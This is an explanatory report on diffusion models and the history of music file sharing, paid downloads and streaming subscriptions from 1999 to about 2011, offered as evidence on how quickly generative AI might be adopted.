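# How long new digital products take to reach the mainstream: music piracy, streaming and what they suggest about AI adoption

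## How the spread of a new product is measured and modelled

Diffusion is the spread of a product or practice through a population over time. Researchers have measured it for hybrid seed, new drugs, farm machinery, dishwashers and personal computers. Recorded music is also a good case to study because within about twenty years listeners went from buying compact discs to copying files from strangers' computers, then to buying downloads, then to paying a monthly fee for a catalogue they do not own. Past adoption curves like these are among the few pieces of evidence available for forecasting the spread of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, code or other content on request).

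The San Francisco company Listen.com began selling Rhapsody, which offered unlimited on-demand streaming for a flat monthly fee, on 3 December 2001 (Boulton, *Listen.com Pumps up Volume on Rhapsody*, 2001). Streaming first earned more than half of the American recorded-music industry's revenue in 2016, according to the industry's trade association, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA, 2017). Those fifteen years are a long time for a product that needed no factory or shop. By contrast, Napster, the free file-sharing program released in 1999, drew millions of users before a court ordered its suspension in the summer of 2001 (DW, *Online Music at a Price*, 2001).

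### Launch, lag and mainstream

A diffusion lag is the number of years between a product's launch and the point when it reaches a given level of use. The lag depends heavily on which launch date and level of use the researcher chooses.

Streaming's launch could be dated to December 2001, when Rhapsody first sold Americans an unlimited subscription. It could also be October 2008, when Spotify, the Swedish service that later led the market, opened in several European countries, or July 2011, when Spotify reached the United States. The Rhapsody date is suitable for measuring how long the idea took to catch on. But Rhapsody's first catalogue came from independent labels, according to DW, so Americans who wanted the hits had little reason to sign up that winter. The Spotify dates are therefore fairer for measuring how fast people take up a good version. They are also biased, because nobody could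 have known in 2008 which service would last, and counting from the eventual winner's launch leaves out the years in which other companies tried.

The end point is defined just as loosely. "Mainstream" usually means about half, but that can be half of people, revenue or listening time, and some writers use a tenth instead. Friedlander's *News and Notes on 2016 RIAA Shipment and Revenue Statistics* puts streaming's share of US music revenue at 9% in 2011 and 51% in 2016, so it passed a tenth in about 2012. The resulting lags, in calendar years, are as follows.

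| Launch | To a tenth of US revenue (about 2012) | To half of US revenue (2016) | To one paid subscription per ten US residents (after 2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhapsody, US, 2001 | about 11 | 15 | more than 15 |
| Spotify, Europe, 2008 | about 4 | 8 | more than 8 |
| Spotify, US, 2011 | about 1 | 5 | more than 5 |

Streaming earned most of the industry's money in 2016, when there was only about one full paid subscription for every fourteen Americans (an average of 22.6 million subscriptions in a country of some 323 million people). More people than that were listening, since families share subscriptions and many listeners use a free, ad-funded tier. The RIAA also counts internet and satellite radio as streaming, and without them, services that let the listener pick the track earned at most 39% of the 2016 total. Part of the rise in streaming's share came from a fall in other revenue. If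 all other revenue had held at its 2015 level, streaming would have ended 2016 at about 46%.

None of these figures measures how often people used the services. Breadth of use is how many people use a product at all, and intensity is how often and how much they use it. Half of adults may have tried a product years before half use it daily.

### The S-curve and the case of hybrid corn

Adoption plotted against time usually makes an S: a slow start, a fast middle, and a levelling off at a ceiling, which is the number or share of people who will ever adopt. The best-known early study of why some S-curves are steeper than others concerns corn. The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, took the share of corn acreage that American farmers planted with hybrid seed, state by state and district by district, and fitted a logistic curve to each:

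N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − t₀)))

Here N(t) is the share of acreage under hybrids in year t, K is the ceiling, b is the slope, t₀ is the year in which the share reaches half the ceiling, and e is the constant 2.718. Growth is fastest at t₀, and the curve is symmetrical around it. Griliches could therefore describe each area's history by an origin, a slope and a ceiling, and ask what explained each one. He explained in a later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), that a slope of 1.00 means an area took four years to go from 12% to 88%, and a slope of 0.5 means it took eight.

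Griliches dated the start of adoption in each area to the year in which hybrids reached 10% of its corn acreage. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois got there in 1936, parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for the delay. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s, because seed companies had gone first to the places where the market was densest and entry cheapest. Much of the apparent slowness in adoption was therefore due to a lack of suitable seed. Similarly, Americans could not subscribe to Spotify in 2009 because it was not yet available in the United States.

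Once farmers could buy the seed, profit explained much of the difference in how fast they adopted it. Hybrids outyielded the old varieties by roughly 15 to 20% nearly everywhere, so farmers gained 7.5 to 10 bushels an acre where the yield had been 50, but only 3 to 4 where it had been 20. Farms with more acres of corn gained more in total. Griliches expected larger gains to speed adoption because they gave farmers a stronger incentive and were easier to notice. Farmers doubted the new seed and nearly always tried it on part of their land first, and a large difference in yield becomes clear in fewer seasons than a small one.

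Profit also affected the ceilings. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt had switched almost completely to hybrids, while in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas hybrids had levelled off at about 30 to 60% of acreage because the seed was not profitable on poor land. Griliches added that a ceiling can change, for example when breeders produce better hybrids.

Sociologists had explained the timing of adoption by farmers' education, wealth and personality. Griliches tried without success to explain the differences between states using measures of living standards, though he granted that such traits may well determine which individuals adopt first. He also admitted that poor people and poor corn land usually went together, which makes it hard to separate the sociological explanation from his own, based on profitability. His best counterexample was the western edge of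 the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow even though the farmers were not poor. *Hybrid Corn Revisited* (Dixon, 1980) re-examined how much profitability explains, using later data and better estimating techniques. Looking back, Griliches was not entirely happy with modelling adoption as a function of time, and in his thesis he had sketched a version in which profitability directly determined the rate of adoption.

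For music, the equivalent of profit is how much better off a listener is with the new product, after paying for it, than with the next best option, which for many listeners in 2001 was free.

### Who adopts when

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the rural sociologist Everett Rogers divided adopters into five groups by when they adopt: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%) and laggards (the last 16%). As Mahajan, Muller and Srivastava (1990) explain in *Determination of Adopter Categories by Using Innovation Diffusion Models*, Rogers derived these percentages by assuming that adoption dates follow a normal distribution and dividing it at the mean, at one standard deviation on either side, and at two standard deviations before the mean. The labels are now common in business, and the percentages are often quoted with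 them as if they had been measured. Mahajan and colleagues objected that Rogers gave no reason why the groups should be the same size for every product.

The percentages are also hard to apply while a product is spreading, because they are shares of everyone who will eventually adopt it, and nobody knows that number at the time. A service with 10 million users is still reaching early adopters if 70 million people will eventually use it, but it is already halfway if the total will be 20 million.

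### The Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, proposed an equation for the timing of first purchases and tested it on eleven consumer durables. In its usual form it reads

F′(t) = (p + qF(t)) (1 − F(t))

F(t) is the fraction of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, and F′(t) is the rate at which that fraction is growing. The fraction yet to adopt is 1 − F(t). Each year a proportion p of these people adopt independently, for example because of advertising, and a further proportion q times F(t) adopt because others already have. Bass called p the coefficient of innovation and q the coefficient of imitation. Multiplying F(t) by the ceiling, written m in the literature, gives the number of people who have adopted. If p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic curve, and a product with no users never gains any.

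*A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) reports averages of p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 across 213 published applications. With these values, 3% of eventual adopters join per year at the start. The rate rises to (0.03 + 0.19) × 0.5, or 11% a year, when half have adopted, and falls below 4% by the time 90% have, because few people are left to adopt.

Adoption peaks at time t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q), where ln is the natural logarithm. For the average product, that is ln(12.7) / 0.41, or about 6 years. If p is only 0.003 and q is unchanged, the peak comes at ln(126.7) / 0.383, or about 13 years. Solving the equation for other points on the curve gives the following.

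| Share of eventual adopters | Years, p = 0.03 | Years, p = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 12.7 |
| 90% | 11.8 | 18.4 |

Cutting p to a tenth of its value adds nearly five years to the time taken to reach the first 10%, but less than two years to the climb from 10% to 90%. A product with such a low p looks like a failure for years and then spreads at a fairly normal pace. The low value is realistic. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) estimated about the same p for the personal computer. The computer's q was also lower, at 0.25, so its peak works out at about 17 years.

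Rogers and Bass define "innovators" differently. Rogers uses the word for the first 2.5% of adopters, while Bass uses it for people who decide to adopt independently of earlier buyers, some of whom adopt late. Mahajan and colleagues derive a formula by which Bass's innovators make up about 21% of all adopters when p is 0.03 and about 4% when p is 0.003.

### What the equations leave out

The case for the Bass model is that it fits many products in many countries, as *Diffusion of New Products*, a review of its uses, describes. But Kohli and colleagues call it excellent at "backcasting", or fitting a sales curve that is already complete, and unreliable for forecasting early in a product's life. They used four, six or eight years of sales for 32 household products to forecast the next one to three years. The average error was 34% with sales data alone, and 26% when they added what they knew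 about similar products and about how long each had taken to get going. All 32 products had succeeded, so the test was easier than forecasting sales of a product that might still fail.

The measured lag also depends on where measurement starts. Researchers in this tradition commonly start when sales reach 1 to 3% of their peak or of cumulative sales, partly because nobody keeps records before then. Kohli and colleagues studied the omitted years and found that substantial sales came an average of 8.3 years after the last patent before launch. The gap ranged from zero for the electric knife to 23 years for the dishwasher. Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, measured from the product's introduction instead. Sales of 16 kinds of household durable introduced after the Second World War grew slowly for an average of six years and then jumped, unlike a smooth S-curve. By the time of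 the jump, 1.7% of the market had bought one and the price had fallen to 63% of its original level. Rhapsody was six and a half years old when the Los Angeles Times, in *Rhapsody launches digital download store to compete with iTunes* (2008), reported that its various services together had just under 3 million subscribers, about 1% of the US population. Whether those years count as part of the lag depends on the convention used.

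The basic equation also leaves out price, improved versions of the product and competitors. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how later researchers added them. One version multiplies the adoption rate by a factor that depends on price changes, another lets each generation of a product take buyers from the one before, and a third has two brands competing for the same customers. Researchers have also added a term for people who stop using the product, which matters for subscriptions because Bass modelled first purchases and subscribers can cancel. These additions improve descriptions of past adoption more than forecasts, because a forecaster who puts price into the equation then has to forecast the price.

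Complements, the other things a product needs in order to be useful, are even harder to model. Mobile phones, for example, need transmission towers. Kohli and colleagues list missing complements among the reasons why sales stay low after a product is ready, but the basic model can only represent them as a low p or a low q. A low p fitted to music subscriptions after 2001 would not show whether listeners disliked renting music, had no smartphone to play it on, or were getting the same songs for free.

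## 1999–2011: File sharing spread in months while legal subscriptions stayed small

Rhapsody had to compete with free songs copied from other people's hard drives. In June 1999 Shawn Fanning, an 18-year-old American student, released Napster, a program for file sharing. Its users copied files directly from each other's computers, mostly without the copyright owner's permission. Fourteen months later about one in twelve Americans who were online at home used Napster, whereas Rhapsody took ten years to reach a million subscribers.

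### How Napster worked

Napster handled MP3s, audio files small enough to send over the connections of the time. Anyone could make them from a compact disc with "ripping" software. According to the ruling in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (Ninth Circuit, 2001), the appeal in the record companies' case against Napster, a user installed Napster's free program, registered a name and put some MP3s in a shared folder. Whenever the user logged on, the program sent the names of those files to Napster's servers, which kept an index of the files offered by everyone online at that moment, while the songs stayed on users' own computers.

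To find a song, a user typed in a title or an artist. The server searched the file names in its index and returned a list of matches. When the user picked one, the server sent the internet address of the computer that held the file, and the user's computer copied the file directly from it.

Napster therefore stored no recordings and paid no one for them. Its catalogue grew with its audience, because people who came for music could also share their own files. It included out-of-print albums, live recordings and anything else users had chosen to copy. The trial court found that as much as 87% of the files might be copyrighted.

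### How fast it spread

Napster (2000) announced that it had recorded its millionth download on 19 November 1999, five months after the program's release, and its 20 millionth on 13 July 2000, without any advertising. Those numbers are worldwide and cumulative, so they include people who tried the program once. Media Metrix (2000), an audience-measurement company that tracked the computer use of a panel of more than 100,000 people, estimated that 1.1 million Americans used Napster at home in February 2000, 4.9 million in July and 6.7 million in August. The August figure was 8.5% of everyone online at home.

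People who installed Napster tended to keep using it. Nearly 80% of those who had it on their computers opened it in March 2000, compared with less than 40% for RealPlayer and Windows Media Player, according to Internet News' *Jupiter, Media Metrix Yield Data on Napster Explosion* (2000). The comparison slightly favors Napster, since many people had media players they had never chosen to install.

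Napster use peaked in February 2001. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* (2001) reports 26.4 million home users across 14 countries that month, including 13.6 million in the United States. Together, the 26.4 million users spent 6.3 billion minutes in the program, or about four hours each.

Price is the obvious explanation for why file sharing spread so fast, but it also helped that many people already had what they needed to use it. In February 2000, some 78 million Americans were already online at home, and 36 million of them used a program that could play audio or video, so they didn't have to buy anything else. Since there was no advertising, the Bass model implies that users must have come mostly through friends or news coverage, and the lawsuits generated a lot of coverage.

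### From Napster to Kazaa and LimeWire

Because every search went through Napster's servers, a court could stop the whole network by ordering one company to act. The record companies sued in December 1999, and in February 2001 the appeals court upheld the central findings against Napster. The company began blocking copyrighted songs and shut the network down in July 2001. Between February and June of that year, the number of home users in the countries that Media Metrix tracked fell by 31%, and the total time they spent in the program fell by 65%. The average user's time fell from about four hours a month to two. Many people evidently still opened Napster but found less there.

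Kazaa, Morpheus, LimeWire and several other programs were ready to replace Napster. They didn't need a central index like Napster's because users' own computers did the searching. Stereophile's *Study: Filesharing Shows No Slowdown* reported that 6.9 million people used Napster's successors in August 2001, a month after the shutdown. That spring, Kazaa and Morpheus each had fewer than a million American home users. By the first quarter of 2002, according to Daily Research News Online's *Online File Sharing Thrives in USA* (2002), Kazaa had 4.6 million and Morpheus 7.1 million, and by the autumn Kazaa had 9.4 million. No single program had yet matched Napster's American peak, though HITS Daily Double's *Stop Your Swapping* reported that the leading ones together had passed it.

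In September 2000 the research firm Forrester correctly predicted, in *Music And Book Industries To Lose $4.6 Billion By 2005*, that neither lawsuits nor copy protection would stop file sharing, and that suing Napster would push its users towards services that were harder to reach.

By the spring of 2003, 29% of American internet users, or about 35 million people, downloaded music files, according to a telephone survey described in Pew Research Center's *The RIAA lawsuits against online music file sharers* (2004). They made up about 12% of the population, less than four years after Napster's release. The survey took place just before the record companies began suing individual users in September 2003. Paid subscriptions had not reached a tenth of the population even fifteen years after Rhapsody's release.

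### Did file sharing cause the fall in record sales?

American record sales fell as file sharing spread. *Recording Media* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2008), using RIAA figures, shows that the value of shipments fell 19%, from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $11.9 billion in 2003. But the number of CDs shipped rose slightly in 2000, the year Napster took off. There was also a recession in 2001, and DVDs and video games were competing for the same money.

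Surveys gave conflicting answers about whether file sharing reduced music sales. Forrester surveyed 1,000 online consumers in 2002 and reported in *Downloads Did Not Cause The Music Slump, But They Can Cure It* that it saw no evidence of frequent digital music users buying fewer CDs. A year later, the same firm reported in *CDs And DVDs To Go The Way Of The LP* that half of those who downloaded music admitted to buying fewer. Sales data from the measurement company comScore showed that Americans spent 25% less on music ordered online in the first three quarters of 2002 than a year earlier, while their online spending on all products rose by nearly 30%. The people most able to share files seemed to be cutting back hardest, although online shoppers may also have been the keenest buyers of DVDs and games, which could explain some of the drop.

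Economists also had trouble measuring how downloading affected sales, because popular albums are both bought and copied more than unpopular ones. A simple comparison therefore makes downloading look good for sales. To isolate its effect, researchers need something that changes how much people download but does not otherwise affect how many records they buy.

In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, the economists Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007) matched server records of 1.75 million downloads from the last four months of 2002 to the American sales of a large number of albums. To isolate the effect of downloads, they used school holidays in other countries. When schools abroad close, teenagers there have more time to share files, which makes songs easier for Americans to find and copy, but the holidays should not otherwise affect how many CDs Americans buy. The estimated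 effect on sales was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their least favourable estimate, reported in Harvard Magazine's *Upside for Downloads*, was that the industry lost one CD sale for every 5,000 songs downloaded.

Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel asked American college students in 2003 which albums they had bought, which they had downloaded and what each was worth to them. To estimate the effect of downloading on purchases, they used differences in broadband access, since students with fast connections download more. In *Piracy on the High C's* (2004), they estimated that each downloaded album reduced purchases by about 0.2 albums, "although possibly much more". At twelve songs an album, that is about one lost sale for every 60 songs downloaded, roughly eighty times the rate in Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's worst case.

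Some of the gap may arise because the studies' methods can detect different effects. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf looked for changes over a few months, so their results would barely reflect listeners who had stopped buying CDs for good in 2000. Rob and Waldfogel relied on students' memories, and students downloaded more than most people. Broadband is also an imperfect source of variation in downloading, because keen music fans may be more likely to pay for it. According to the RIAA's summary of Rob and Waldfogel's study (2006), downloading probably cut the students' purchases by about 10% in 2003. If the whole country had behaved like these students, downloading would explain roughly half of the fall in sales since 1999.

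Stan Liebowitz, another economist, reviewed the methods researchers had tried and concluded that file sharing had seriously reduced record sales. Every study he looked at agreed except a widely publicised one, whose conclusions he called highly implausible. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016) wrote in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited* that the effect was still in dispute.

The evidence that downloading reduced music sales is stronger than the evidence that it had no effect, but an estimate of one lost sale per download is far too high. The students in Rob and Waldfogel's sample valued the music they downloaded at a third to a half less than the music they bought, so they would not have paid full price for much of it. Among the University of Pennsylvania undergraduates in the sample, downloading cut spending on hit albums from $126 to $100 per person but left each student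 better off by the equivalent of $70, a benefit that legal services had to compete with.

### The first subscriptions

The five major record companies did not have a legal alternative on sale until December 2001, two and a half years after Napster appeared. They split into two groups. Warner, EMI and Bertelsmann, BMG's parent company, owned the distributor MusicNet with the software company RealNetworks, which sold the music through its RealOne service. Universal and Sony set up Pressplay, which also licensed EMI's songs. A fan of both U2, who recorded for Universal, and a Warner band would have needed two subscriptions.

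Rhapsody, which opened the same month, belonged to neither camp. Its music came from independent labels, and its owner, Listen.com, had signed up 46 of them. Boulton wrote that Listen.com had "backing from all of the Big 5 record companies". Streaming Media's *Listen.com Launches Music Subscription Service* explains that the five had invested in Listen.com but had not licensed their recordings to it.

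Rhapsody added the majors' songs over the following seven months. Haley (2002) reported in *Lycos Music* that by June 2002 it offered more than 10,000 albums from four of the five. Universal, the largest, signed in July, which made Rhapsody the first online service with permission to offer songs on demand from all five, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Listen.com Gets Rights to Catalogs*. It then had about 175,000 tracks, by HITS Daily Double's count. July 2002 is therefore the earliest that a typical pop fan might have wanted Rhapsody, and by then Kazaa had millions of users.

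The services also limited what subscribers could do with the music. DW reported that RealOne customers could download about 100 songs a month and lost them all if they stopped paying. Neither RealOne nor Rhapsody let subscribers burn songs onto CDs or move them to a portable player. Pressplay first loosened its limits in 2002, according to Internet News' *Pressplay Goes Unlimited, Rhapsody Does DirecTV*. Mix, a magazine for recording engineers, listed Pressplay's new terms as unlimited streaming for $9.95 a month, with permanent downloads for less than a dollar each. By spring 2003, Rhapsody had 330,000 tracks and let subscribers burn many of them for $0.79 each, according to Converge Digest.

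| Service | Price | Catalogue | What the customer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealOne, December 2001 | $9.95 a month | About 100,000 songs from Warner, BMG and EMI | Download about 100 songs a month, for as long as the subscription lasted |
| Rhapsody, December 2001 | $5.95 or $7.95 a month | 46 independent labels | Stream without limit on a computer |
| Pressplay, 2002 | $9.95 a month | Sony, Universal and EMI at launch | Stream without limit; buy permanent downloads for under $1 |
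| Rhapsody, spring 2003 | $9.95 a month | 330,000 songs from major and independent labels | Stream without limit; burn many songs to CD for $0.79 each |
| iTunes Store, April 2003 | $0.99 a song | Major labels | Keep the song, burn it to CD, copy it to an iPod |

Warner's Paul Vidich told the Los Angeles Times in 2002 that "most consumers listen to music in CD players". A subscription that worked only on a computer gave those people no way to play the music on their stereo or in the car.

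### Why the labels insisted on copy protection

Copy protection, or digital rights management, encrypts a song so that only approved software can play it. The software checks for a valid licence before it unlocks the file. A subscription licence has an expiry date, so if the customer stops paying, the file stays on the disk but no longer plays.

Forrester argued against copy protection in 2000 on the grounds that one person who breaks it can share the result with everybody else. In practice nobody had to break it, because ordinary CDs carried the same songs unprotected. The restrictions therefore fell mainly on paying customers, who got a less useful file than Kazaa's users got for free.

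However, copy protection was harder to remove from subscriptions than from individual sales. A shop was paid for each unprotected song it sold, but subscribers to a $10 service with unlimited unprotected downloads could have cancelled after a month and kept everything they had downloaded. Amazon began selling unprotected MP3s in 2007, and Apple removed protection from most of its catalogue in 2009, but subscription services kept it. Their subscribers had to wait for portable devices that could check a licence.

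### Why the iTunes Store succeeded sooner

Apple opened the iTunes Store on 28 April 2003 and sold songs for $0.99 each. Eight months earlier, Forrester had listed what any paid service must offer in what it called a Music Bill of Rights: music from every label, the freedom to burn it or copy it to a player, and payment by the song or album. Forrester did not expect the labels to agree to standard terms of this kind until 2005, but Apple met most of the list in 2003. Its songs were copy-protected, but buyers could burn them to CD and put them on an iPod.

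The store's lack of a monthly fee was a bigger advantage than its price per song. A Rhapsody subscriber could burn a song for $0.79 that spring, 20 cents less than Apple charged, but first had to pay $9.95 a month. At Apple's store, a curious listener could try buying music this new way for a dollar and keep the song. Like the Corn Belt farmers who first planted hybrid seed on part of their land, iTunes customers could start small. They also no longer had to buy an album to get one song.

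Rhapsody failed even though people had heard of it. About 1.4 million Americans visited Listen.com's sites in March 2004, compared with 2.3 million for iTunes, according to comScore figures that Pew published. Many of the Listen.com visitors did not subscribe.

RIAA data in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2011) show how far paid downloads and subscriptions diverged. The download figures cover every store, including Apple's, which was the largest.

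| Year | Downloaded songs and albums | Subscriptions | Average number of subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $499 million | $149 million | 1.3 million |
| 2006 | $857 million | $206 million | 1.7 million |
| 2007 | $1,227 million | $201 million | 1.8 million |
| 2008 | $1,668 million | $221 million | 1.6 million |
| 2009 | $1,984 million | $213 million | 1.2 million |

Competition from free music cannot explain why subscriptions stayed small while download sales quadrupled in four years, because both faced it. Free music may still have held both back, and many iTunes customers were probably former CD buyers who had never used Kazaa. The better explanation is what customers got for their money. A downloaded song was theirs to keep and worked on the player they already owned. Apple did not license its copy protection to rivals, so songs from a subscription service would not play on an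 iPod.

Downloads did not make up for the fall in CD sales either. CD sales fell from $11.4 billion in 2004 to $4.3 billion in 2009, a drop more than three times as large as total download revenue in 2009.

### What forecasters expected

Market researchers had expected subscriptions to do much better. Chief Marketer's *Digital Music Sales to Reach $5.4 Billion By 2005* reported that Jupiter, an internet research firm, was already predicting before its 2000 merger with Media Metrix that most digital music sales would come from subscriptions. In July 2001 Jupiter forecast subscription revenue of $1.2 billion in 2006 and about $700 million from downloads (ClickZ, *Online Music Sales Grow, Labels Prepare for Digital Downloads*, 2001). Early in 2002 it lowered the subscription figure to $1.0 billion but still expected subscriptions to be the dominant digital format by the end of 2003 (ClickZ's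 *Stop the Music* gives its year-by-year estimates).

Forrester predicted in 2002 that digital music would be worth $2.1 billion, or 17% of the market, in 2007. In 2003 it predicted that downloads would make up a third of music sales within five years. By July 2004 Jupiter had grown cautious and expected digital music to reach only 12% of spending in 2009, according to CDRinfo's *Digital Music Sales Will Hit $1.7 Billion in 2009* (2004).

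The table compares these forecasts with the RIAA's figures. It lists phone sales, mostly ringtones, separately because the forecasters probably did not have them in mind.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual, without phone sales | Actual, with phone sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, 2001: subscriptions in 2006 | $1.2 billion | $0.21 billion | – |
| Jupiter, 2001: downloads in 2006 | $0.7 billion | $0.86 billion | – |
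| Jupiter, 2002: subscriptions in 2005 | $0.8 billion | $0.15 billion | – |
| Forrester, 2002: all digital in 2007 | $2.1 billion (17%) | $1.46 billion (14%) | $2.34 billion (23%) |
| Forrester, 2003: downloads in 2008 | 33% of sales | 19% | – |
| Jupiter, 2004: all digital in 2009 | $1.7 billion (12%) | $2.24 billion (29%) | $2.97 billion (39%) |

Jupiter overestimated subscriptions nearly sixfold and slightly underestimated downloads. Its forecast of $1.9 billion in total digital sales for 2006 was still close to the actual figure of $1.86 billion, but TWICE, a trade magazine for electronics retailers, noted that 42% of those sales came from music for mobile phones. The accurate total is therefore not good evidence that Jupiter understood the market.

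One reason for the error may be that Jupiter relied on what people said they wanted. In its June 2001 survey, 59% of music fans said they were interested in an online subscription, but four years later the country had only 1.3 million subscribers. The survey's question about the features of a paid service was a better guide, with 48% choosing the ability to copy downloaded songs and 36% the ability to play them on any device. Jupiter pointed out that neither MusicNet nor Pressplay would offer these features at launch, but still forecast more than a billion dollars for subscriptions.

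Jupiter also repeatedly cut a broader forecast that included CDs ordered over the internet. In July 2001 it expected sales of $6.2 billion in 2006, and early in 2002 it expected $5.5 billion. By July 2003, Zee News reported, it expected $3.3 billion in 2008. The original forecast had online sales reaching 32% of the American market in 2006, but in the RIAA's consumer survey for that year, internet orders and downloads together made up about 16% of spending.

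After cutting its forecasts for three years, Jupiter went too low in 2004. It underestimated how quickly people would buy downloads, and it was even further off on the collapse of the CD. It forecast digital sales of $1.7 billion in 2009, or 12% of the market, which implies a total market of about $14 billion. The actual total that year was $7.7 billion. Jupiter also said in 2004 that subscriptions would overtake downloads "over time", which they did, but well after the forecast period had ended.

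In Europe, Forrester repeated Jupiter's early mistake. In 2003 it predicted digital sales of €1.3 billion, 13% of the market, by 2007 (*Downloads Will Account For 13 Percent Of Europe's Music Market In 2007*). Its later report, *Legal Music Downloads In Europe Will Hit Nearly €4 Billion In 2011*, estimated 2006 sales at €279 million, or 3% of the market, and moved the expected boom to 2011.

### The Open Music Model

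Shuman Ghosemajumder, a graduate student at the MIT Sloan School of Management, made a more radical proposal in 2002. His thesis, *Advanced Peer-Based Technology Business Models*, recommended that the industry stop selling recordings one at a time and charge a flat monthly fee for unlimited music. The plan later became known as the Open Music Model. He set five conditions for a service that could survive alongside piracy:

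- Users may share files with one another.
- The files are in open formats, with no copy protection.
- Any copyright holder can register and receive payment.
- Customers can pay in several ways.
- Competing services can work with one another, so that none has a designed monopoly.

Ghosemajumder argued that people used file-sharing programs mainly for convenience and secondarily because of cost, so the service with the most music would attract the most people. He estimated that supply and demand would balance at $9 a month at the time, but recommended $5 as the best long-run price and expected revenue of more than $3 billion a year. That would require about 50 million subscribers at $5 a month.

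No major label tried the whole plan, but online services tried parts of it. From 2002, Rhapsody charged $9.95 for on-demand streaming, close to his $9. In 2005 Yahoo launched an unlimited service with copy protection at $5 a month. The number of subscribers nationwide rose by only half a million over the next two years and then fell. A low price was evidently not enough while the music was locked to particular software and devices.

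That is consistent with his emphasis on convenience, though it cannot show that an unprotected service would have done better. His prediction that services with copy protection would fail held for downloads, where the stores eventually dropped it, but not for streaming. Streaming services kept the protection and later reached a mass audience at about $10 a month. By then the protection was less of a nuisance because phones could play the protected songs anywhere.

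### Rhapsody's slow decade

Rhapsody had about 750,000 subscribers in 2008, or about a quarter of 1% of the American population. The 3 million or so reported that year covered all its owners' services. In the Los Angeles Times' *Online music* (2011), Jon Healey reported that the high counts of earlier years included customers who had signed up only for cheap internet radio. The relaunched Napster, by then a legal subscription service, also had about 750,000 subscribers in 2008. The two services' combined 1.5 million was close to the RIAA's average of 1.6 million for the whole country.

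Nakashima (2011) wrote in *Rhapsody passes million US subscriber milestone* that Rhapsody's subscriber count had "hovered around 800,000 for years". It probably fell below that for a time. Rhapsody's president, Jon Irwin, told Healey that the company had been losing subscribers in the late 2000s and that the total had "almost doubled" since early 2010, which would put the low point above 500,000.

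Rhapsody's users spent more on CDs and downloads than other listeners, according to the market research firm NPD (Nieva, 2011, *Rhapsody*). Russ Crupnick of NPD called Rhapsody a service "for the hardcore music user" and doubted that the company could turn 800,000 subscribers into 8 million. Earlier free trials had not helped much because they required a credit card number, which put many people off.

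Irwin blamed the losses of the late 2000s on the price of listening away from the computer. Rhapsody charged $15 a month for a plan that included phones and portable players. It persuaded the labels to accept lower fees for mobile listening and cut the price to $10. In 2010 it let subscribers store songs on an iPhone. In August 2011 the phone company MetroPCS began including Rhapsody in a $60 monthly plan. In October Rhapsody bought Napster and took over its remaining customers.

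In December 2011, ten years after its launch, Rhapsody announced that it had passed one million subscribers. For the first time, more than half of listening took place on devices other than personal computers, and smartphones alone accounted for 40%. The timing fits the idea that subscriptions had stayed low for lack of a portable device with an internet connection, but does not prove it. The price cut, the MetroPCS deal and the purchase of Napster all came within about two years, and Irwin would not say how many of the million subscribers had come from Napster. Sirius XM, which sold satellite radio mainly to drivers, had more than 21 million subscribers at the time. Spotify, which had opened in the United States only that July, already had 2.5 million paying customers worldwide.

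## 2003–2014: What legal enforcement did to piracy

Record companies could also help services like Rhapsody by making free music less attractive. Someone who pirates a song has to find the file and may pick up a virus, feel ashamed or face a lawsuit. Supporters of enforcement argued that increasing these drawbacks would move people to legal sources. In 2003 an RIAA spokesperson told InternetNews (*File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat*) that the real measure of success was "the long-term growth and success of the legitimate online music marketplace", not traffic on the file-sharing networks.

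Some people who stop copying songs will go without them rather than buy them, so a fall in piracy need not raise sales.

### Lawsuits against American file sharers

The RIAA announced in June 2003 that it would collect evidence against individual file sharers, and on 8 September the record companies sued 261 of them. Over five years they sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to *RIAA v. The People*, a critical history by the digital-rights group EFF. The RIAA sued some people by mistake, including a few who had died. The labels could demand up to $150,000 per song, but China Daily (2004) reported that most early settlements were for $2,500 to $7,500. A defence lawyer told Intellectual Property Watch (*Both Sides Claim Victory In US Music Industry File-Sharing Litigation*, 2008) that defendants usually settled, guilty or not, because a lawyer would have cost more.

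The risk to any one downloader was small. If about 35 million Americans were downloading music, as Pew estimated for spring 2003, then 30,000 cases in five years amounted to about one for every 1,200 downloaders. At $5,000 a case, the average cost was less than a dollar a year per downloader. If the lawsuits deterred downloading, it was because people overestimated the risk or feared the worst case.

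At first the lawsuits seemed to work very well. Between the spring and the end of 2003, the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% to 14% (Mark (2004), *RIAA Lawsuits Chilling Illegal Downloads*), leaving about 18 million downloaders. Rainie, Madden and colleagues (2004) wrote in *The impact of recording industry suits against music file swappers* that the suits appeared to have had a "devastating impact". By February 2004, however, the number was back up to 23 million. Pew Research Center attributed the rise to new paid services and, in some cases, a move to less conspicuous file-sharing programs. Pew's question did not distinguish legal downloads from illegal ones, so iTunes customers counted as downloaders too.

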